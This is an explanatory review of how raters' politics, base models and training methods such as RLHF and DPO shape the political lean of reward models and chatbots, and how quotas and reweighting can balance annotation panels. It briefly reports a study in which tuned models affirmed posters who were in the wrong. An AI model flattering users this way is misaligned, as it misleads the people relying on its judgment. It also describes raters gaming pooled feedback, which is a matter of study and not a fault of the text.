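A reward model trained on equal numbers of raters from each side can still favor one side's answer. In the voter ID example, it gives answer 1 the higher score because group A prefers answer 1 by 80% to 20%, while group B prefers answer 2 by only 70% to 30%. The two answers score equally when 40% of raters come from group A. On another question, group B might have the stronger preference, and a different mix would be needed, so no fixed ratio can make the scores equal on every topic.

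A gap of zero doesn't guarantee a neutral chatbot either. It leaves the odds of the two answers as they were before training, so a chatbot that gave answer 1 three times as often as answer 2 will continue to do so. If it gave them equally often, half its users will get one partisan answer and half the other, so each user will still read a one-sided answer even though the answers are balanced overall.

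Raters can choose an even-handed third answer only if it is among the candidates. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces a preference dataset from five countries, found that none of its training methods steered models towards particular values when the candidate answers were drawn repeatedly from the same model. If every candidate has the same slant, training on raters' choices among them can't remove it, whatever the mix of raters.

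Pooled choices are also a poor record of how much the outcome matters to people. A rater who finds an answer insulting may contribute one choice against it, the same as a rater who finds it slightly worse than the alternative. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that when users' preferences differ, standard RLHF can in the worst case produce a chatbot that leaves them far less satisfied on average than the best available one would.

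*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters could also exploit the pooling. Suppose the pool is evenly split and members of group B always choose answer 2, even in the 30% of comparisons in which they prefer answer 1. The pooled share falls from 55% to 40%. With λ at 0.1, the chatbot goes from favouring answer 1 by 7 to 1 to favouring answer 2 by about 58 to 1. Group A could do the same for answer 1, and the ratings would then be poor evidence of what either side thinks of the answers.

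### Tuning a chatbot on one side's ratings

Many developers now leave out the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains the chatbot itself to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, compared with its earlier version. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, DPO has the same aggregation problem, because it still contains a reward, only an implicit one. An answer's implied score is λ × log(new probability / starting probability). Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and fitting the pooled share gives:

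λ × log(new odds / starting odds) = log(p / (1 − p))

This is the earlier result rearranged, so the ideal odds are again about 490 to 1 and 7 to 1. Experiments in *BA-DPO* (2026) support the general point, since DPO picked up the annotators' shared bias in every model and setting tested. The biases were either artificial or real annotators' preferences about length and formatting, and none was political.

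*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested political differences with real raters. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific, and each person rated five of a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. The chatbot had no safety filtering, and for some responses the researchers had told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Participants said on a five-point scale how much they agreed that each response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, helpful or stereotyped.

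Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly in their toxicity ratings, which matches Kumar and colleagues' finding for online comments, but conservatives rated the responses as more emotionally aware and more sensitive. The abstract gives the increase for emotional awareness as 27.9%, but the body of the paper gives 27% for emotional awareness and 27.9% for sensitivity. These are increases in the odds of a higher rating, not in the ratings themselves, so if 40% of liberals agreed that a response was emotionally aware, about 46% of similar conservatives would.

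Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune two versions of each of seven small open models, one on liberals' emotional awareness ratings and the other on an equal number of conservatives' ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini classified each response as emotionally aware (1) or not (0). The liberal-tuned versions scored 0.049 higher on average (p = 0.010), or about five more emotionally aware responses in every hundred. The two versions did not differ significantly in toxicity (p = 0.500). Because both were trained on emotional awareness ratings, the toxicity result measures only a side effect of that training. It doesn't show how models trained separately on liberals' and conservatives' toxicity ratings would differ.

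Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings were less emotionally aware. DPO trains a model on which response a group rated higher, so a group's tendency to rate all responses highly has little effect. Generous raters may also have distinguished less sharply between responses, leaving the models less to learn from. Alternatively, liberals' standard for emotional awareness may have been closer to GPT-4o-mini's.

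Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the judge, GPT-4o-mini, 85% of the time, but the small sample means a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Random mistakes by the judge would have made the difference between the versions look smaller than it was. But if the judge's standard happened to match one side's, that could create a difference, and an overall agreement rate wouldn't reveal it.

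The small number of raters per response, 3.1 on average, is a bigger problem. Only 19% of participants were conservative or "rather conservative", compared with 54% on the liberal side. With three randomly assigned raters, about 53% of responses would have had no conservative rater, and only about 39% would have had at least one rater from each side. The liberal and conservative training sets therefore consisted largely of different responses, so some of the difference between the tuned models may come from which responses each side happened to see.

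Repeating the test on seven models doesn't solve this, because all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings. A better control would split the liberals at random, train one model on each half and measure how far apart those two end up. The study is reasonable evidence that one side's ratings can shift a chatbot's tone slightly, at least for prompts about gender. It says little about how pooled ratings would settle a dispute over voter ID laws. (The researchers also compared ways of aggregating the ratings, which is a separate question from whose ratings they used.)

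### Experiments with simulated partisans

Two experiments from 2026 varied the politics of the feedback more sharply, but they used survey answers instead of recruiting annotators. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) used Pew surveys that record how Democrats and Republicans answered the same questions. They tuned two copies of a model with DPO, one on choices by simulated users who were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other with those shares reversed. The penalty weight was 0.1, as in the voter ID example.

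They then asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The two Qwen2.5-1.5B copies chose different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs for each model, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats than the other copy's. For Qwen, the difference also appeared on issues left out of training, such as foreign policy. It appeared less consistently for the other two models.

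The experiment also shows how far real training can fall short of the ideal odds. When the penalty weight stayed at 0.1 but training used a lower learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two, the copies differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. The formula therefore predicts the direction in which feedback changes a chatbot much better than it predicts the size of the change.

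In a smaller test with one run per condition, the researchers increased the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50 and kept the party shares the same. The copies moved further apart, from different answers on 20.6% of questions to 32.9%. More feedback from a skewed pool reinforced the skew, as the theory would suggest. Replacing the partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population had the opposite effect:

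| Feedback drawn from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The last figure is a rough control, since by then both copies were learning from the same population and differed only by chance. Pooling made the copies more alike, but that does not mean it made them neutral. Törnberg and colleagues say that pooling leaves open whose preferences define the shared target.

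The simulated users were much more uniform than real people. Every simulated Democrat favoured whichever available answer was most popular with Democrats, even if many real Democrats disagreed with it. In the voter ID example, this would turn group A's 80% into 100% and group B's 30% into 0%. Real feedback with the same party shares would probably make the copies differ less.

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, simplified the groups in a similar way but asked whether equal amounts of feedback have equal effects. They tuned four models separately on each party's most common survey answers, using the same 939 questions and 28,170 answer pairs per party. Both versions matched their own party better on new questions after tuning, but the Democratic version improved by 6.1 percentage points more (95% interval 1.3 to 11.4). It had also started closer to its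 party, so equal feedback widened the gap.

The tuning also affected how the models responded to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The Democratic versions affirmed the posters more than the Republican versions did, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. This fits Ali and colleagues' finding that liberal feedback produced more emotionally aware responses, although affirming someone isn't the same as being aware of their emotions. The agreement across four models is encouraging, but Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so it's unclear how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

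They suggest that the Democratic versions may have improved more because earlier training had already moved the models towards liberal opinions, so Republican feedback would have had to reverse some of that shift. They did not test this explanation. Republicans' answers may also have been harder to learn for other reasons, such as more disagreement within the party.

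## The political lean of existing reward models and its sources

Zhao and colleagues suspected that earlier training had moved their models towards liberal opinions. Researchers can look for such a lean in released reward models without knowing who the annotators were. One method compares a model's scores for matched left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Another converts the model's scores for each possible answer to a survey question into percentages, then finds the group of people whose answers were most similar. The two methods have produced very different results.

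### Scoring matched statements

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of political statements, which they call TwinViews. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs and a more sustainable future, and the right-leaning one is that clean energy subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money.

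The researchers scored the statements with three released reward models: one from the RAFT project, one from OpenAssistant, and UltraRM. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The larger models leaned further left, but the three also differed in training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to draw out false answers, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They started with three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, and ran each combination of size and dataset five times. In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements scored higher on average than right-leaning ones.

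The lean varied by topic. The table shows the score gap on six of the 15 topics the researchers list, calculated by combining the baseline and topic estimates from their regression. Positive numbers mean left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Three released models | Models trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Healthcare | 0.54 | −0.02 |
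| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

Taxation was the only listed topic on which the released models favoured right-leaning statements, and that gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The models trained on truthfulness favoured them on five topics: the three with negative figures in the table, plus education and higher education.

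If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.37 means that raters would prefer the left-leaning statement about 80% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means 52%. The lean from truthfulness training is therefore slight, though fairly consistent in direction. It could still matter when a chatbot is trained on the scores, because with a penalty weight of 0.1, a gap of 0.07 would double the odds of the left-leaning statement.

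The pairs don't always match in tone. In the clean energy example, the left-leaning statement promises a benefit and the right-leaning one makes a complaint, so a reward model that favoured optimistic sentences would appear to lean left. The right-leaning statements were also less distinctive. When the researchers used Gemma, a small Google model, to classify both kinds, it gave the correct label an average probability of 0.81 for left-leaning statements and 0.65 for right-leaning ones. Fulay and colleagues accept that they can't entirely rule out a systematic difference in style.

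A chatbot also rarely answers a political question with a one-sentence opinion. A reward model could score the left-leaning statement above the right-leaning one and still score a balanced answer above both.

### Matching survey answers

Elle compared seven released reward models with people's answers in two datasets, OpinionQA and PRISM. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA as a tool for comparing language models with public opinion polls. OpinionQA contains 493 questions from Pew surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. PRISM records people's feedback on chatbot conversations along with traits such as age, education and region, but not their political party.

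For each question, Elle scored every possible answer and converted the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of answer *i* = e^(score of *i*) / sum of e^(score) over all the answers

Elle then measured how far these shares were from those of each group. For OpinionQA, where the answers usually run along a scale, the distance depends on how much of the total has to move and how many steps it has to move. The match on a question with *N* possible answers is:

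match = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

A match of 1 means identical shares, and 0 means that the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale.

The reward models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 and those who named their party as "Other" also ranked high, while people at the ideological extremes ranked low. The order of the groups was similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, or 0.83 among the party groups. The match with all respondents varied more between models, from 0.73 to 0.93 on PRISM.

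Elle also tried prompting the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, for example by adding a short description of that member's politics. This did not reliably bring the models' scores closer to the group's answers.

### Why the two measures disagree

The match with less educated Southerners is not evidence of a conservative lean. The South has many conservatives, but also many Black Americans, most of whom vote Democratic. The choice of reward models also cannot fully explain the difference between the studies, because both tested the same version of UltraRM.

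The two methods can give different results even for one model and one question. Suppose a survey question has two answers, and the reward model scores the liberal answer 0.2 higher. Converting the scores to shares gives the liberal answer 55%. The table compares that share with invented survey results for three groups. The last column repeats the comparison for a chatbot trained on these scores with a penalty weight of 0.1. The chatbot started with no preference between the answers and, after training, gives the liberal one 88% of the time.

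| Group | Choosing the liberal answer | Match with reward model | Match with trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 90% | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Politically mixed group | 55% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Conservatives | 30% | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The reward model prefers the liberal answer, but it matches conservatives' answers better than liberals' because its preference is weak and the liberals are nearly unanimous. This could also be why people at the ideological extremes ranked badly in Elle's study, if their answers were more one-sided than other people's. Which answer the reward model scores higher is more useful for predicting what a chatbot will do after training than how closely the model matches a group's survey answers.

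The datasets also differ in subject matter. TwinViews consists of partisan disputes, while OpinionQA includes questions such as whether robots will take over people's jobs. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that a single left–right scale cannot fully describe a model's politics. They found that closed commercial models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models with public weights. Elle, like Fulay and colleagues, could test only reward models that anyone can download, so their results may not hold for those behind the leading chatbots.

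### Annotators, instructions and facts

Annotators are an obvious possible source of a left lean, because online annotator pools lean left, but public preference datasets seldom let researchers check who the annotators were. Some reward models, including Starling, one of the seven that Elle tested, also learned from AI feedback.

Instructions can produce a lean even in a politically balanced pool. If a company tells its raters to penalise hostility towards minorities, raters of either party who follow the rule will mark down the TwinViews statement that LGBTQ+ rights "undermine traditional values". The prompts and draft answers can also produce one. If the left-leaning drafts happen to be better written, conservatives may choose them for their quality, and the reward model may learn to favour left-leaning answers.

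Companies can also write rules to counter a political lean. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the company's chatbot for answers that fit a list of written character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Crowd workers' politics should have less influence on this part of training, though someone still has to write the traits and decide which answers fit them.

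In their truthfulness experiment, Fulay and colleagues replaced raters' preferences with true and false statements, and a slight left lean still appeared. Before training, they removed the political material they found through a keyword search followed by a manual check. This material made up about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and included 35 science questions about climate change. A separate check with GPT-3.5, on 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found little political content.

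They then tested whether style could explain the lean. For example, false statements and right-leaning ones might both contain more words such as "not". The researchers trained a simple model that used only words and phrases of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the facts written by language models, so style may well explain the result for that dataset. It did not reproduce the pattern on the other three datasets. However, short phrases capture little of a sentence's tone, so a larger model could still have learned to favour calm, textbook-like prose.

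Left-leaning statements might also score higher because more of them are accurate, given the evidence that conservatives have shared more links to low-quality sources. But many TwinViews statements are about what the government should do, which can't be fact-checked. If accuracy explained the lean, it should also be larger for climate change than for labour unions, yet in the models trained on truthfulness it was about three times as large for unions.

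Another control would be to train the same models with the true and false labels swapped. If learning to reward truth causes the left lean, these models should lean right. If they still lean left, the lean more likely comes from something they learned before this training.

### What the base model contributes

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on vast amounts of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of that earlier learning remains in the reward model. They used ten leading reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, to score hundreds of one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the scores for words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", with those for words about communion, such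 as "love" and "friends".

Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than reward models built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. When one developer trained both kinds on the same preference data, the Llama version still ranked "Freedom" first, while the Gemma version ranked "Love" first. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models gave these words, before they were turned into reward models.

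To test the cause directly, they trained new reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training, then levelled off without closing. They then used a different dataset and varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

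Reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from the other two even after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, also differed strikingly from each other, although their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

These experiments are strong evidence that the base model affects a reward model's values, but agency and communion are not the same as left and right. Christian and colleagues also tested words linked to five moral concerns. In earlier psychological studies, American liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity than liberals did. For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked fairness and authority words higher than Gemma-based models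 did, while Gemma-based models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. Each family therefore favoured a mix of liberal and conservative concerns.

Inheritance could still explain the lean in Fulay and colleagues' truthfulness experiment, because all 12 combinations started from Pythia models. But Fulay and colleagues cite work by Santurkar and colleagues in which base models leaned further right and moved left after fine-tuning. Inheritance and fine-tuning could both contribute if a language model learns from its original training text to associate truthful or helpful writing with liberal opinions. The association might have little effect until developers train the model to be truthful or helpful.

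### Isolating the annotators' contribution

To measure how much annotators contribute to a reward model's political lean, researchers would need to vary the annotators' politics and hold everything else fixed. Liberals and conservatives would rate the same pairs of answers under the same instructions, and the researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's choices. They would then repeat the process with a second base model. The table shows how the results might look, using invented score gaps between left-leaning and right-leaning statements.

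| Base model | Trained on liberals' choices | Trained on conservatives' choices |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Here, switching the annotators changes the gap by 0.4 and switching the base model changes it by 0.2. The average of the four figures is also 0.4, so a substantial left lean would probably remain if both parties had equal influence. It could come from the instructions, the draft answers, the test statements or something both base models learned. Researchers could vary the instructions and drafts in the same way.

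Researchers would also need many ratings, and several training runs for each combination to measure how much the results vary by chance. With only a few thousand comparisons, the base model may outweigh the annotators' influence, making that influence look smaller than it would in a commercial dataset. Ali and colleagues came close to this design by tuning the same chatbots on each side's ratings, but the two sides had rated largely different responses.

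### Tests of finished chatbots

The answers users see reflect all these influences, along with any instructions the company adds after training. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed 10,007 Americans anonymised answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics and asked them to compare the answers' slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned significantly towards Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a left lean in nearly all the models' answers.

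Democrats saw the lean too, so Republican suspicion of AI companies can't fully explain the result. People were also unlikely to be simply mistaking accurate facts for liberal opinions, because the topics mostly involved trade-offs between values. But the study measured perceptions, which depend on where people place the political centre. Adding a one-sentence instruction to be neutral significantly reduced the perceived lean, particularly among Republicans, which makes a chatbot's slant a poor guide to its annotators' politics.

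OpenAI also tested its own models for political bias in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), using about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, a version of the model under test, graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions moved answers further from neutrality than charged conservative ones did.

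OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including those about recipes and code. If one response in a hundred were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's test used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as requests for essays defending each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a chatbot had given both sides equally helpful answers.

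| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

People in the earlier perception study also saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted, although that study predated GPT-5. Anthropic's comparison was not entirely equal, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' standing instructions while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change the results. The scores also don't show which side a chatbot favoured when it treated the two differently.

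Both companies relied on language models as judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs they both graded for even-handedness, while human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. But models can agree because they share a bias, and Sakhawat and colleagues found that language models frequently classed neutral news articles as left-leaning. The two graders also applied the standard differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders' scores differed most for Llama 4.

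Developers have since replaced the models in these tests, but Anthropic still checks its models for political even-handedness, as in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. There, the company confirms that crowd workers help improve its models by choosing between answers. It describes these workers' pay and working conditions but not their politics, so outsiders can't compare the chatbot's political lean with that of its raters.

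## Balanced panels and reweighting

A team that knows its raters' politics can correct a partisan imbalance before or after collecting ratings. It can set a quota for each group in advance, so that once the Democratic places on a panel are full, only Republicans and Independents can join. Or it can recruit without quotas and use post-stratification, which weights the ratings so that each group's influence matches its share of a chosen population.

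### How quotas and weights work

After their pilot attracted mostly Democrats, Weerasooriya and colleagues reserved six of the twenty places on each panel for Democrats, six for Republicans and six for Independents. The other two places went to whoever accepted first. The final pool of 753 people was 35% Democratic, 35% Republican and 30% Independent. Random panels of twenty from the pilot's pool would have included six or more Republicans about 30% of the time and six or more Independents about 2% of the time. Quotas slow recruitment, however, because a team drawing on the pilot's pool has to screen about 55 people to find six Independents.

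Post-stratification needs no extra recruits. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, borrow the usual formula from survey research:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the pool

The table applies it to the pilot's pool, with the final study's shares as the target.

| Group | Share of pool | Target share | Weight |
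|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 66% | 35% | 0.53 |
| Republicans | 23% | 35% | 1.52 |
| Independents | 11% | 30% | 2.73 |

In the earlier example, 70% of Democrats, 50% of Independents and 30% of Republicans would flag a comment. The overall flag rate would be 59% in the unweighted pool and 50% in the weighted pool.

Weighting makes the result less precise, because it depends heavily on a few people. Survey researchers measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision. For 100 raters from the pilot's pool, it is:

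(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 100² / (66 × 0.53² + 23 × 1.52² + 11 × 2.73²) ≈ 65

The 11 Independents account for more than half of the bottom line. If a quota had produced the target shares directly, all 100 raters would have had equal weight and the team would have lost nothing.

Weighting is worth the loss of precision if the groups differ enough. In this example, it removes an error of about nine percentage points and raises the standard error, the typical size of a chance error, from about five points to six. But if 52% of Democrats, 50% of Independents and 48% of Republicans would flag the comment, the panel's lean would distort the result by less than one point, and weighting would make the estimate worse on average. Weighting is therefore more useful for training a classifier, where chance errors largely cancel out across many comments, than for deciding how to label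 a single comment.

Weights can also distort votes on small panels. If three Democrats, one Republican and one Independent rate a comment and the team takes a weighted vote, the Independent and any one other rater would outvote the remaining three.

### Training a classifier on weighted ratings

Eckman and colleagues tested weighting in a simulation based on 3,000 tweets, each with twelve real judgments of whether it was offensive. They imagined a population in which half the annotators were lenient and half were strict. The lenient annotators were 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the real annotators to call a tweet offensive, and the strict ones were 5 to 30 points more likely.

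One dataset had six lenient and six strict ratings per tweet. Two skewed datasets had three strict ratings per tweet, with six lenient ratings in one and nine in the other. To balance the smaller skewed dataset, the researchers copied each strict rating once, which has the same effect as doubling its weight. Copying adds no information, and by the formula above, the resulting twelve ratings are only as precise as eight independent ones.

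The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each dataset and compared its scores with the share of annotators who had called each tweet offensive. The skewed data made the scores less accurate, and the error grew as the two types of annotator differed more. With the copied ratings, the scores were about as accurate as with balanced data. F1, which measures only yes-or-no predictions, barely differed between the datasets, so checking F1 alone would not have revealed the problem.

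The correction did not reliably help with hate speech, which was rare in the data. It looked more promising on tweets that the original annotators had disagreed about, where politics is also more likely to affect the labels.

The simulation is a favourable test because lenient and strict annotators differed only in the trait the researchers corrected for. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the chosen trait is related to the ratings. Party may be the wrong trait even when ratings differ politically. In Sap and colleagues' first study, racist beliefs predicted ratings of anti-Black posts better than conservatism did, so a panel balanced by party could still be unrepresentative in its racial attitudes.

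### What weights can't repair

If a political group is absent from a panel, the reweighting formula divides by zero. This happens often on small panels. A team can calculate weights across the whole dataset instead, but a comment whose panel had no Republicans still has no Republican ratings. A team that leaves this gap is in effect assuming that Republicans would have agreed with the people who rated the comment.

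Weights also fail, as do quotas, when the people recruited from a group differ from the rest of it. Suppose 30% of all Republicans would flag the comment but 45% of those on the platform would. The weighted result would be 55% instead of 50%.

Quotas also give people a reason to lie about their politics. When the Democratic places are full, a Democrat can still earn the fee by claiming to be a Republican. Asking about politics in an earlier survey, before people know which answer will qualify them for work, removes much of that incentive.

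### Balanced crowds and professional fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test of balanced panels for misinformation. Facebook supplied articles that its systems had flagged as likely to need checking, and the researchers used 207 that made a factual claim in the headline or first sentence. In February 2020, 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk each rated 20 of the articles after reading only the headline and first sentence. Half also saw which site published each article. Three professional fact-checkers read all 207 articles in full and researched them.

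The researchers built balanced crowds by repeatedly drawing equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans at random from each article's raters. They then correlated each crowd's average rating with the fact-checkers' average. The fact-checkers' own ratings correlated with each other at 0.62. Crowds of eight who had seen the source reached 0.58, which was not significantly lower. Without the source, crowds needed twelve people to reach a correlation that was not significantly lower (0.57). With 22 people and the source shown, the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than the correlation among fact-checkers.

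That comparison slightly favors the crowds, because averaging three fact-checkers removes some of their individual quirks and makes the average easier to match than any one of them. If the three were equally consistent, a correlation of 0.66 with their average would correspond to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, below the 0.62 correlation between fact-checkers. That is still a good result for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article, at a cost of roughly $0.90 for ten ratings.

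Allen and colleagues also compared balanced crowds of 26 with crowds from one party. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than Republicans did. All-Democratic crowds needed only about half as many people to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement, but they did not do significantly better than balanced ones (p = 0.35 for the correlation). Balancing the parties therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, once the crowd was large enough. It also doesn't seem to be why the crowds were accurate. Since 54% of the whole sample preferred the Democrats, an unadjusted crowd would probably have performed much like a balanced one.

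The main argument for balance here is that both sides might accept the result. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans considered fact-checkers biased. If those Republicans are right, agreement with fact-checkers is a biased measure that makes the Democratic crowds look better than they are.

### Less favourable results with fresh news

The other study Martel cites in support of crowds, *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021), is much more cautious. The researchers collected 12,883 ratings of 135 popular articles within 72 hours of publication. They explain the differences between the two studies in *A Modest Ox*, published in Tech Policy Press.

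| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Picked out by Facebook's systems, from mainstream and low-quality sites | The most popular from low-quality sites |
| Age when rated | Often months or years | Under 72 hours |
| What the crowd read | Headline and first sentence | Full article |
| Main measure | Correlation with fact-checkers' average rating | Share of verdicts matching fact-checkers' most common verdict |

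Balanced crowds and randomly chosen ones both matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time. A single fact-checker matched the other fact-checkers' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining ratings reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a single fact-checker on the same articles.

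The choice of articles could explain much of the gap. Godel and colleagues used only articles from sites known for publishing false stories, and in their preliminary research people judged mainstream news more accurately. Timing may matter too, because some of Allen's participants had probably heard whether an old story was true by the time they saw it.

The two benchmarks are also sensitive to different mistakes. If a crowd rates every article one point too high, its correlation with the fact-checkers doesn't change, but some false articles will score above the cut-off and count as true. Draws and colleagues found that workers on Mechanical Turk were too trusting in this way. When Allen and colleagues turned their own crowds' ratings into verdicts, they chose the cut-off that best fitted the fact-checkers' answers, which was slightly above the middle of the scale. With that cut-off, the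 crowds were right about 74% of the time on articles that had divided the fact-checkers and 83% on those that hadn't. Godel's simplest method took the crowd's most common answer, with no such correction.

Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, nobody can say how much each difference contributed. Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) review the wider research in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* and take the more favourable view, though three of the four researchers also worked on the Facebook study. Godel's test more closely matches the situation of a platform that wants to act on a story in its first few days.

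### Where independents fit

Allen and colleagues asked participants to rate their party preference on a six-point scale with no midpoint, so everyone, including independents, counted as a Democrat or a Republican. This makes balancing simple, but it treats someone with a faint preference like a committed supporter.

Other researchers give independents a third of the places on the panel. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (Stanley, Datta and colleagues, 2026), one Democrat, one Republican and one independent judged whether each of 2,000 YouTube comments expressed regret about a Covid vaccination, and the majority vote decided the label. With one person per group, a Republican with unusual views can misrepresent the party on that comment.

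Equal thirds also give Independents the deciding vote whenever the parties split. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans would flag a comment. A three-person panel like Stanley's would flag it 62% of the time if Independents share the Democrats' view and 38% if they share the Republicans'. In Weerasooriya and colleagues' data, Independents were closest to Democrats on general comments but much closer to Republicans on abortion. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), which covers comments on LGBTQ+ news, Democrats and Independents agreed with each other more than either did with Republicans, so a majority vote with equal thirds would tend to favour the Democratic view on that subject.

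*Hope vs. Hate* also trained separate models on each group's labels. The models' predictions agreed more than the human raters' labels did, but the Republican-trained model was still the outlier among the three.

A team could reduce the problem by asking Independents which party they lean towards. Weerasooriya and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which about 48% of Independents leaned Democratic and 42% Republican. At those rates, their final pool would have been about 49% Democratic and 48% Republican, with 3% leaning neither way. But Independents on a left-leaning recruitment platform may lean further left than those Gallup surveyed, so a team would need to ask its own raters.

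### Adjusting the ratings themselves

Weighting changes how much each person's rating counts. Another approach estimates how a group's ratings usually differ and corrects for the difference. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) considers both, along with modelling the groups separately. It studied people labelling American images and Dutch text and found that gender and political identity were associated with significantly different labels in both countries.

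Adjustment appeals to teams with few raters from one side, because it can correct a conservative's rating even on a panel with no liberals. But the team has to know what correction to apply. In the earlier invented comparison, liberals and conservatives flagged the same share of comments overall, so an adjustment based on overall rates would leave conservatives' lower rate for racial attacks and higher rate for swearing unchanged. A team would have to estimate a separate correction for each kind of content and decide whether to move conservatives towards liberals, liberals towards conservatives, or both towards some average.

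Casas and Williams (2022), in *Labeler Characteristics Bias*, note that researchers often check only whether annotators agree well enough overall before using the labels. Teams that never record annotators' identities can't apply any of these corrections later.

### Choosing the target population

Every quota or weight needs a target. The table uses the earlier example of a comment that 70% of Democrats, 50% of Independents and 30% of Republicans would flag. The shares for the two websites are invented.

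| Target | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Share flagging |
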